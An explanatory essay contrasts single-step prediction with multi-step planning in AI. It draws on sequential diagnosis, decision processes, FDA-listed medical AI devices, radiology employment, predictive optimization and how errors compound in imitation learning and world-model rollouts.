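# Single-step prediction and multi-step planning in AI: why the first came easily and how far systems have moved to the second

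## What separates a single-step task from a multi-step one?

In a *single-step task*, an artificial intelligence (AI) system turns one input into one output and has no further choices to make. For example, it might label a photograph or give a card payment a fraud score. A *multi-step task* requires a sequence of actions, each of which changes what the system faces next. Playing chess and repairing a large computer program are both multi-step tasks. Much of the AI in everyday use handles single-step tasks and leaves the rest of the work to people or ordinary software.

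A single patient's care can involve both kinds of task. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who came to hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs had not helped. A program that labelled a CT scan of her neck "mass" or "no mass" would have a single-step task, because it would be right or wrong about that image and her doctors would do everything else. The doctors have a multi-step task. They choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, start a treatment, and revise it as results come in. Each step can affect later ones, since a biopsy makes sense only if the scan shows something, and a drug she takes today can change tomorrow's blood test.

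Hauskrecht and Fraser (1998), in *Modeling treatment of ischemic heart disease with partially observable Markov decision processes*, observed that diagnosis and treatment "are not separate, one-shot activities". Doctors are unsure which disease a patient has and how the patient will respond, so they interleave diagnosis and treatment. Exams for medical AI have often left out this back-and-forth. The usual question gives symptoms, history and test results in one paragraph and asks for a diagnosis from a list, so the question's writer has already chosen the tests. Nori and colleagues rebuilt 304 published cases so that the doctor or AI system being examined must choose the tests. The case opens with two or three sentences, and a separate program with the full case file provides further findings only on request. Each test adds to a bill, and the final diagnosis can be submitted only once.

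### Classifiers and predictors

A program that labels scans usually comes from *supervised learning*, in which a computer fits a function to examples. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, by Barto and Dietterich, gives the standard account. The learner receives pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, such as the pixels of a scan, and yᵢ is the observed output for it. From these pairs it produces a function h for use on new inputs. If the outputs are discrete ("mass", "no mass"), h is a *classifier*. If they are continuous, such as the profit a bank can expect from giving an applicant a credit card, Barto and Dietterich call h a *predictor*, though the word ordinarily covers both.

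A loss function L(y, h(x)) compares each output h(x) with the true answer y. For a classifier, the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a continuous output, it is the squared error, (y − h(x))². The goal of supervised learning is to find the h with the smallest expected loss, ∑ₓ D(x) L(y, h(x)), where D(x) is the probability of meeting input x. Each input contributes to this sum separately. A mistake on Monday's scan adds one unit of loss but does not change Tuesday's scan, so a classifier that reads a million scans has performed a million single-step tasks rather than one multi-step task.

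All this assumes that D(x) does not change. Statisticians call this assumption i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that the examples do not influence one another and new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The assumption can fail as soon as someone acts on the output. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a program that learns from past data to predict congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic because of the prediction, the prediction no longer holds. The program still makes one mapping at a time, but its outputs now shape its later inputs, and that process needs a separate description.

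### The decision process

Researchers usually describe a multi-step task as a *Markov decision process*, the basic model of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The system acts on an *environment* and receives observations from it. The environment can be a game, a codebase, a company, a street or, here, a patient. Steps are numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

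| Term | Symbol | Meaning | For the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | sₜ | The facts about the environment that determine what can happen next | Her disease and its stage, her kidney function, the drugs in her blood |
| Observation | oₜ | What the system can see of the state | Symptoms, scans, laboratory values |
| Action | aₜ | What the system does | A question, a biopsy, a drug, a decision to wait |
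| Transition | P | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | The chance that a tumour shrinks on this drug |
| Reward | rₜ | A number that scores the result of the step | Recovery, less harm and cost |
| Policy | π | A rule, often a neural network, that picks an action from what the system has observed | The rule by which a clinic chooses tests and treatments |
| Task length | T | The number of dependent steps that the task requires | All the decisions up to her discharge |

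In symbols, the environment moves to the next state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains "Markov" as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If an earlier drug damaged the woman's kidneys, sₜ must include that damage.

Her doctors never see the whole state sₜ. Under *partial observability*, the system cannot observe everything that matters about the state, so the policy has to use the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), because the latest observation may mean little without the earlier ones. The policy picks action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ). A good policy has a high expected return, E[∑ₜ γᵗ rₜ], where t runs from 0 to T − 1 and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

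When T = 1, this framework reduces to the single-step case. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses that fact to contrast two ways of training a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the older way, the prompt is the only state and the reply is the only action. The model receives a score for its reply, and the *episode*, one complete attempt at a task, ends. The newer way trains the model as an *agent* that repeatedly acts and observes the result, so T is greater than 1 and the environment's response is uncertain.

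Gupta's *From Prediction to Action* uses programming as an example of a field that has moved from single-step to multi-step tasks. Models once completed single lines of code, whereas coding agents take a specification, search the codebase, run tests and return a working solution. Gupta also treats single predictions as mere proxies for economically meaningful tasks. That seems too strong, since a correct label has value wherever someone is ready to act on it.

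### What a longer task changes

Any supervised task can be turned into a decision process by treating small losses as large rewards, although Barto and Dietterich see little reason to do so. The reverse conversion fails in general, partly because the inputs no longer come from a fixed distribution D(x). For example, the states that a doctor meets in the second week depend on what she prescribed in the first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) makes the same point about programs that imitate an expert. Their later observations depend on earlier predictions, which violates the i.i.d. assumption and leads to poor performance in theory and often in practice. Errors carry forward because a wrong action can lead to a state that no training example covered.

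In a multi-step task, feedback also comes later and is less specific. A radiologist can tell the scan program what the right label was, but if the patient deteriorates in the third week, nobody can tell from this which of a dozen earlier decisions was at fault or what the right decision would have been. In chess, the reward is zero until the game ends, and then a single number scores the whole sequence of moves. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure.

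The number of possible action sequences also multiplies with each step. With b actions available at each of T steps, there are bᵀ sequences, so ten actions at each of six steps give a million. A policy must also cover unpredictable results. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2005) defines a diagnostic policy as a complete description of the tests and the final diagnosis for all possible combinations of test results. With ten yes-or-no tests, each positive, negative or not yet done, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states of knowledge, and a complete policy specifies the next action in every state it can reach.

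### Planning and execution

*Planning* is deciding which steps to take, and in what order, by considering their consequences. *Execution* is carrying out the steps in the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, apply any discounts, then choose a flight based on cost and travel time. Execution is looking up and combining this information for one flight after another. Either can fail on its own. The agent might misread the thirtieth flight's baggage allowance despite having a perfect plan, or read everything correctly but follow a plan that leaves out the discounts. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to plan or reason.

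Studying execution separately requires measuring *step accuracy*, the probability that a system performs one step correctly. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the system updates its running result properly, even if that result was already wrong, so an early error does not make every later step count as wrong.

A system can foresee the consequences of its actions by using a *world model*, a learned or given model that predicts how the environment responds to them. In the notation above, a world model estimates P and often the reward. It may be exact, like the one a chess program gets from the rules, or uncertain, like the one a doctor relies on. A program that repeatedly applies a one-step model to the model's own output produces a simulated future, or *rollout*. *Search* means comparing several possible action sequences before choosing one.

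A multi-step planner can use a single-step predictor many times. As Barto and Dietterich explain, each observed move from one state to the next is a training example for ordinary supervised learning, so the planner's world model can be such a predictor.

### Task length, context length and memory

Writers on language models use "long-horizon" loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, pull apart three properties that often share the label:

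- Task length belongs to the task. It is the number of sequential decisions or actions that the task requires, whichever system attempts it.
- Context length belongs to the model and is the amount of text that it can read at once.
- Long-term memory belongs to the whole system. A system has it if what it learned in one session is still available in a later one.

Each of these can vary independently of the others. A model with a short context can handle a long treatment if software keeps summarising the patient's file, though a summary may leave out a detail that mattered. A model that can read the entire file at once may still begin the next appointment with no record of the last. An assistant that stores a user's preferences has long-term memory even if every request it handles is short.

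The software that does the summarising is part of the *harness*, which supplies a model with tools, memory, retries and the agent loop. A harness can have a large effect. In experiments by Nori and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 on its own diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850 in tests and visits. They then built a harness in which a single model played five doctors, one of whom objected to expensive tests of little use. With this harness, o3 diagnosed 79.9% correctly at an average cost of $2,397. These results cover one 2025 model on one benchmark, but they show that the route to an answer can improve greatly while the answer's accuracy barely changes.

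A system's *time horizon*, a term that the research organisation METR popularised, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. Tasks that take the same time can have very different numbers of steps. A clerk can make a thousand entries in the time that a mathematician spends on one line of a proof.

### The three levels of a step

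Whether a task has one step or many depends on what counts as a step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows an action to be as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school. Researchers who study language models count steps at three levels, and the same system can be single-step at one level and multi-step at another.

At the lowest level, a step is one pass through the network. The model reads the text so far and produces one *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) models this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. Within a single reply, each action leads to only one possible state, because the model just adds the new token to the end of the text. One pass is a single-step prediction, so a 500-token reply is already a chain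 of 500 predictions, each taking the earlier ones as input.

The middle level counts one whole reply as the step, including any reasoning the model writes first. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) divides the reply into two parts. Given a goal g and an observation o, the model first samples a reasoning trace y from π(· | g, o), then an action a from π(· | g, o, y). The trace influences the action but changes nothing outside the model. At this level an exam question is single-step however long the reasoning is, because the model gives one answer to one prompt. Hu and colleagues call such a task a contextual bandit, the standard name for a task in which the choice doesn't affect later situations.

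The highest level is one turn of the agent loop. The model issues an action, the environment returns a result, and the result is added to the model's next input. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simulated web shop as its example. The observation is the current page and the instruction, the action is a text command to search or to click on "buy now", and the response is the next page. The transition from one page to the next depends on the shop's software and stock, which the model can neither control nor fully see.

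Steps can be counted at nested levels. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) numbers both the turns and the tokens within each turn, and gives a reward only at the last token of the last turn. An agent that takes 40 turns of 500 tokens each would make 20,000 choices at the token level and 40 at the turn level, but would receive only one score. The choice of level therefore matters in training. *Stratagem* (2026) treats each full reply as one action, partly because dividing the credit for a final result among thousands of tokens is so hard. *TRCA* (2026) computes one training signal per turn and applies it only to the tokens of the executable command, not to the reasoning before it.

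So the common remark that a language model only predicts the next token accurately describes one pass through the network, but not what the model can do over a reply or a hundred turns. If the model is given the woman's complete case file and asked for a diagnosis, the task is single-step at the level of the reply. If it has to order the tests itself, the task is multi-step at the level of the turn, although each pass still produces one token.

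## Why are so many successful AI applications single-step predictors?

In 2016, most working AI turned an input A into a simple response B. Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, described it this way to business readers in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016). His rule of thumb was that if a typical person could do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or in the near future. His examples included checking security video for suspicious behaviour, finding abusive posts, and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

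This was largely right for its time. Ng attributed the progress to supervised learning and identified the supply of examples as its main constraint. A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. He also warned that one-second tasks are often part of a larger business process, and that somebody has to work out how the pieces connect.

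The rule was a poorer guide to what would be difficult for AI. It applies only to tasks that take people less than a second, but Ng's other remarks invited people to treat it as a limit. In January 2017 he told an audience that it would be a long time before a computer could conduct an entertaining onstage interview. He also found it inconceivable that computers could learn to think when people know so little about the brain (Lashinsky, 2017, *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones*). Within a decade, language models were writing programs and solving mathematics problems that take people far longer than a second.

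Human thinking time is also a poor measure of which A→B tasks a computer can learn. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. This is a single-step task, but nobody can do it with a second of thought, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold and a photo tagger share a set of favourable conditions for learning.

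### What makes a single prediction easier to automate

Many organisations had labelled examples before anyone thought of training a network on them. A bank's records pair each card payment with any later complaint from the customer, and a search engine logs which result each user clicked. DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 protein structures because biologists had spent decades depositing their results in a public database. Records of multi-step work are less useful. A patient's file shows which treatment she received and what happened next, but not what would have happened if her doctors had chosen differently.

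Labels also make testing easy. Suppose a team tests its program on 10,000 labelled scans that were not used to train it, and it gets 5% of them wrong. The standard error of that figure is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the program's error rate on similar scans is probably within half a point of 5%. The team can compare a dozen versions without involving a patient. It cannot test a new way of treating patients like this, because existing records contain only the results of the treatments already used.

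Feedback can be late or missing even for single-step tasks. A customer may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, and a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was legitimate. But when a label does arrive, it applies to one payment and the one score the model gave it, so credit assignment isn't a problem.

The error calculation above also assumes that the scans don't affect one another. When that is true, a thousand copies of a program can read a thousand scans at once. Programs that rank search results, videos or advertisements only partly meet this condition. People click more on items at the top, and those clicks become training data, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Engineers can reduce the problem by occasionally shuffling the order at random to measure how much of an item's popularity came from its position.

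Ranking succeeded anyway, partly because its errors do little harm. A poor film recommendation wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time. A reader can usually follow a translated web page despite a garbled sentence, and an automated phone line that misunderstands a caller can pass the call to a person. Errors mattered more in early machine translation research, which served government intelligence, because a wrong translation could contribute to a political crisis. Some of AI's commercial success therefore came from finding uses where a system could be wrong fairly often and still be useful.

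People also do much of the work around the prediction. They decide what the program should predict, collect the inputs, and choose what to do with the output, or write ordinary software that does so. To act on a fraud score, for example, a bank needs a rule for blocking payments, staff to answer angry customers, and a procedure for refunds.

### Prediction as a cheap input to decisions

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made this division of labour the centre of their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They define prediction broadly, as using available information to produce missing information, so it includes diagnosing an existing tumour as well as forecasting next month's sales. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, and that when something becomes cheaper people use more of it, including in places where they did not use it before.

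Cheaper prediction should lower the value of human prediction, which is a substitute. It should also raise the value of complements such as data, judgement and the ability to act, much as cheaper coffee raises the demand for milk. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "judgement" to mean working out how much each possible result matters.

Fraud scoring shows why a decision needs judgement as well as a prediction. Let p be the predicted probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, and c the cost of blocking an honest one. Allowing the payment has an expected cost of pL, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Blocking is cheaper when

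p > c / (c + L).

If L is $190 and c is $10, the bank should block any payment with a fraud probability above 5%. If the bank decides that offending an honest customer costs it $50, the threshold rises to about 21%. The bank should then allow a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, which it would have blocked at the lower threshold, although the prediction is the same. Payment records can help estimate p, but they don't determine how much the bank should care about embarrassing a customer.

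On this account, the effect of AI on a job depends on how much of the job is prediction. Cheap image reading would make most radiologists unnecessary if reading images were nearly all they did, but it might make them more productive and more sought after if reading images were only one part of their work.

### Radiology after ten years

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took the first view in 2016. He urged people to "stop training radiologists now" because he expected algorithms to soon read scans better than doctors. Radiologists are still in demand a decade later, as Jones (2026) notes in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

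Many AI products have reached the market, so a shortage of them does not explain this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorized for sale. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries with decision dates up to June 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76.2%. The FDA authorized 18 such devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

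Each entry on the list is one authorization, so a new version of an old product can be counted again. When Alshahrani grouped the versions together, 1,195 devices remained. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in. The list also does not record how many hospitals use a device, or how often.

The radiologist Pouyan Golshani attributes radiology's lead to images that were already digital and in standard formats, and to existing hospital software that delivered each scan to whoever would read it. He gave this explanation in *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from GigHz, the company he founded. In internal medicine, he pointed out, the relevant facts may be scattered across notes, laboratory results, medication lists and earlier visits. His study of the FDA list did not test this explanation,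 but the explanation fits the conditions that helped single-step prediction elsewhere.

Most of the devices appear to be single-step predictors. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorts the 1,357 entries on the FDA list in January 2026 by main function.

| Main function | Examples of what the device provides | Share of entries |
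|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images and signals | A marked lesion or fracture, a reconstructed image | 57.5% |
| Decision support and prediction | A risk score, an alert about an urgent scan | 28.0% |
| Treatment planning and support | A radiotherapy plan, an implant size, guidance during surgery | 7.7% |
| Measurement and modelling | A measurement from a heart ultrasound | 5.7% |
| Workflow and information management | Routing of images to other software | 1.1% |

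Interpretation, prediction and measurement together make up 91.2% of the entries. This is only a rough estimate of the single-step share, because Rowe and colleagues classified devices by purpose rather than by number of steps. A dose calculator, for example, falls under treatment planning but maps one set of inputs to one answer.

As of September 2026, no FDA-authorized device used generative AI or a large language model, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA was still working out how to regulate such devices. In August it published a discussion paper on generative devices that also covered agents, and asked for comments by 19 October (FDA, 2026).

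People still do most of the remaining work. One common type of device checks head scans for signs of bleeding or stroke and alerts a clinician, so that urgent cases can be reviewed sooner. *AI in imaging* (2024) quotes the conditions attached to such products, which are "not intended to be used as a primary diagnostic device" and leave the clinicians who receive an alert responsible for reviewing the full images. But McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, describe a range of roles for AI in image interpretation that extends to reading images with no clinician review.

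Eadicicco (2026) interviewed specialists for *This job has become the ultimate case study* and found that, for now, physicians still make diagnoses, examine patients and write reports. They use AI to prioritise scans, improve image quality and help summarise reports. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

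Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's theory predicts this outcome if image reading is only one part of the job, but the outcome doesn't prove the theory. An ageing population needs more scans whether or not AI helps to read them, and adoption may also just be slow. René Vidal, a professor of engineering and radiology, told Eadicicco that developing, testing and getting approval for a tool could take around eight years. The 5% rise is also a projection, and it might change if a device could safely read whole categories of scan alone. The evidence does rule out Hinton's timetable. Even if he was right about how accurately algorithms would read images, he was wrong to infer that hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists.

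### When an accurate prediction leads to a bad decision

Researchers have mostly tested whether AI medical devices are accurate, not whether they help patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 cleared devices, in which researchers found registered prospective trials for only 34. Just three devices had evidence on outcomes that directly matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The other devices may still help patients, but accuracy alone can't establish that they do.

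One reason is that decisions change outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This pattern was real, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

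The model estimated P(Y | x), the probability of death (Y) for a patient with characteristics x under the care such patients had usually received. The hospital needed P(Y | x, do(a)), the probability of death if it chose treatment a, for each treatment it could offer. The "do" marks an action someone deliberately takes, rather than one observed in the records. More records of the same kind would make the estimate of P(Y | x) more precise, but they would not give the hospital P(Y | x, do(a)).

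The same gap can lead a clinic to treat the wrong people even when every risk score is correct. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a drug and two patients. The first has a 40% chance of deteriorating with or without the drug. The second has a 20% chance without it and a 5% chance with it. A clinic that ranks patients by risk will give the dose to the first patient, who gains nothing, even though giving it to the second would cut that patient's risk by 15 percentage points.

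A program may also accurately predict something other than what its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, which its users treated as a measure of medical need. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

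In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) build on these problems to make a general case against using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They call this practice "predictive optimization". One example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. They examined eight consequential applications and found that the same objections applied to all of them. Besides the two problems above, the people in the training data may differ from the people the system is later used on, and people may change their behaviour to get a better score. Redesigning the software does not easily remove these faults, so Wang and colleagues put the burden on developers to show that deployment is harmless.

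Their argument applies much more strongly to a forecast about a defendant than to a label for a CT scan. The mass in a scan is already there or not, and the label can't change that, whereas whether a defendant commits another crime may depend on what the court does now. Defenders of risk scores can reply that judges also have to guess about the future, often less consistently. This is a fair reason to compare the software with the judges it would assist or replace, but it doesn't help if both are trying to predict the wrong quantity.

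### How much AI use is still single-step?

The FDA list describes one regulated field well, but it isn't representative of AI applications overall. Chatbots and coding tools reach far more people, and the companies that run them have published some data on how people use them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified messages from consumer accounts. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, such as a draft or code, and 11% did neither. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* reported that users of its Claude models handed over a whole task with little further discussion in 39% of conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77% of the use was automation of this general kind.

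These figures show people delegating more, but they don't measure the share of multi-step work. A user who asks for a press release and accepts the first draft has delegated a whole task, but the model completed it in one reply. A programmer who keeps discussing the work with a coding agent may count as collaborating rather than delegating, even if the agent edits files and runs tests dozens of times. Counting conversations also gives a quick question the same weight as an afternoon of programming. Both reports describe 2025, so they probably understate how much people delegate in late 2026. The figures are still strong evidence that people use AI for more than classification and scoring, though plenty of the AI in use does only that.

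In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that the "prediction machine" view led people to underestimate what came next. He says that supervised learning dominated AI between 2012 and 2019, and that forecasters assumed future systems would be better versions of the same thing. His evidence includes a table of what AI could do, taken from Ng's 2016 article. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among the most prominent abilities of AI systems by 2025.

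Erdil finds the same mistake in later economic forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. Language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. A cost saving of about 15% on these tasks gives a productivity gain of around 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for somewhat better language models. He objects to the 20% because it is based on a fixed set of tasks that AI can do, and that set is the thing most likely to change.

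The criticism is persuasive when applied to forecasts of technology. Erdil's alternative, reasoning from the difficulty of a task and the computing power of the human brain, is much less secure. He arrives at a chance of at least 10% for human-level AI by 2030, but only by assuming that the computation needed to discover the right algorithms is equally likely to fall in any of some fifteen or more orders of magnitude. Forecasters can also make the opposite error. Hinton based his forecast on what the systems of 2016 would become, and still misjudged what would happen to radiologists.

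Language models are literally predictors, but defending *Prediction Machines* on that basis gives up much of the book's original claim, which is that prediction is an input people combine with their own judgement and action. If predicting tokens can produce a working program, the system has taken over some of that judgement and action.

Language models succeeded partly by easing the shortage of labelled data that Ng had called the "Achilles' heel" of supervised learning. Any text can provide its own labels, with the text so far as A and the next token as B. Each pass through the network is still an A→B mapping of the kind Ng described, even when a coding agent chains thousands of them together.

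## What happens when a one-step predictor is run many times in a row?

In the simplest model of a long chain of predictions, every step succeeds with the same probability p, the steps are independent of one another, and the system never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. The probability of getting through two steps is p × p, and the probability of getting through n steps is pⁿ. To find the task length that a system completes with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

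n = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (0.693 / 0.01005). At 99.9% accuracy per step, that rises to about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed 50% of the time | Length completed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 steps | 1 step |
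| 0.99 | 36.6% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 90.5% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

Even a small error rate therefore makes long tasks likely to fail. A program that gets 99% of its steps right fails nearly two out of three 100-step tasks. It succeeds at least nine times in ten only on tasks of ten steps or fewer. Whatever the per-step success rate p, the task length at which a program succeeds 90% of the time is about 15% of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, because p cancels out of the ratio.

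The same formula also means that when step accuracy is already high, small gains greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −ε, so the 50% length is roughly 0.69/ε, and halving the error rate doubles that length. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Going from one step to two at a 50% success rate requires raising step accuracy from 50% to 71%. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires raising it from 98.9% to only 99.5%, a gain that would hardly show on a test of single steps.

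Real systems break all three assumptions. Some language models become less accurate as a task goes on, so the formula overestimates their chance of success. It underestimates that chance for systems that detect and fix their mistakes.

### When mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

A learned policy can do worse than the formula predicts because its mistakes can lead to states that its training data did not cover. Suppose a program learns to steer in a racing game by imitating a human player who keeps to the middle of the track. If the program steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, where the program had fewer training examples and is more likely to go wrong again. Testing the program on recordings of the human player won't reveal this, because the player was rarely near the edge.

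Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task length T. A rough version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. At each step, it has at most a probability ε of making its first mistake, and in the worst case every step after that also goes wrong. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

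ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is no more than T²ε.

Take a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the program would make 0.1 mistakes on average. The T²ε bound allows 10. A bound only limits how bad things can get, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

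T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 4.7 mistakes, 47 times as many as if mistakes didn't affect later steps. For T = 200 it is about 17.7, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. The expected number of mistakes follows exactly this formula for a program that repeatedly copies a single bit from its own previous output. After one copying error, every later copy is wrong until a second error flips the bit back.

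Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on the expert's own behaviour, as usual. That policy then takes control, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The algorithm trains a new policy on all the examples collected so far and repeats the cycle. In the racing game, the program would drift towards the edge during training and learn how the player would have steered back.

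DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε in the states it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTε over T steps. DAgger finds a policy that comes within a constant of this bound, provided that some policy can fit the combined examples well. If u is 2, the bound for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 is 0.2 before adding the constant, compared with 10 for plain imitation. But u is small only if the expert can recover quickly, as a good driver on a wide track can correct a bad turn of the wheel within a few steps. On a cliff road, u may be close to T, and then the bound is no better than plain imitation's. The method also needs an expert who can label thousands of new states, which may be expensive or impossible.

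Later work weakened the case against plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied programs trained with the *logarithmic loss*, −ln(q), where q is the probability the program gave the expert's actual action. The sum of these losses over a demonstration is −ln of the probability the program gave the whole sequence of actions, so training fits complete sequences as well as single actions. Foster and colleagues proved that, for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total error grows in proportion to T rather than T². If the total reward for success doesn't depend on the task's length, the number need not grow at all.

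These results don't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given and asked how much it could worsen performance. Foster and colleagues asked how many complete demonstrations a program needs. Their result also assumes that the program uses the same policy at every step and can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game *BeamRider*, making the task longer did not widen the gap between the program and the expert, once they adjusted rewards for length. They still expect instability in practice, and think that interaction with the expert can help in ways that existing theory doesn't capture well.

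### The one-step trap

World models have a similar problem. One way to predict what will happen in 40 steps is to train a model to predict one step ahead and then apply it 40 times. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls reliance on this method the "one-step trap". The method would work with a perfect one-step model, but learned models have errors, and those errors compound from step to step. The number of possible futures also multiplies with every uncertain step.

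How badly the errors compound depends on the environment and the model. Suppose that each prediction adds a new error δ and multiplies the error already present by a factor λ. After n steps the total error is

δ(λⁿ − 1)/(λ − 1),

or nδ if λ is exactly 1. After 40 steps, the error is about 121δ if λ is 1.05, 40δ if λ is 1, and just under 10δ if λ is 0.9. In the last case, old errors fade faster than new ones build up, so even a very long rollout never has an error above 10δ. A one-step accuracy test measures δ, but it gives no information about λ.

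Branching creates a separate difficulty. If each of 40 steps can turn out in two ways, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible futures. A planner cannot examine them all, but a sample may be enough. To produce each sampled future, called a rollout, the planner picks one outcome at random at each step, according to the model's probabilities. The precision of an average over the rollouts depends on how many there are and how much their results vary, not on the number of branches. Sampling may miss rare disasters entirely, however, and it doesn't correct a model whose probabilities are wrong.

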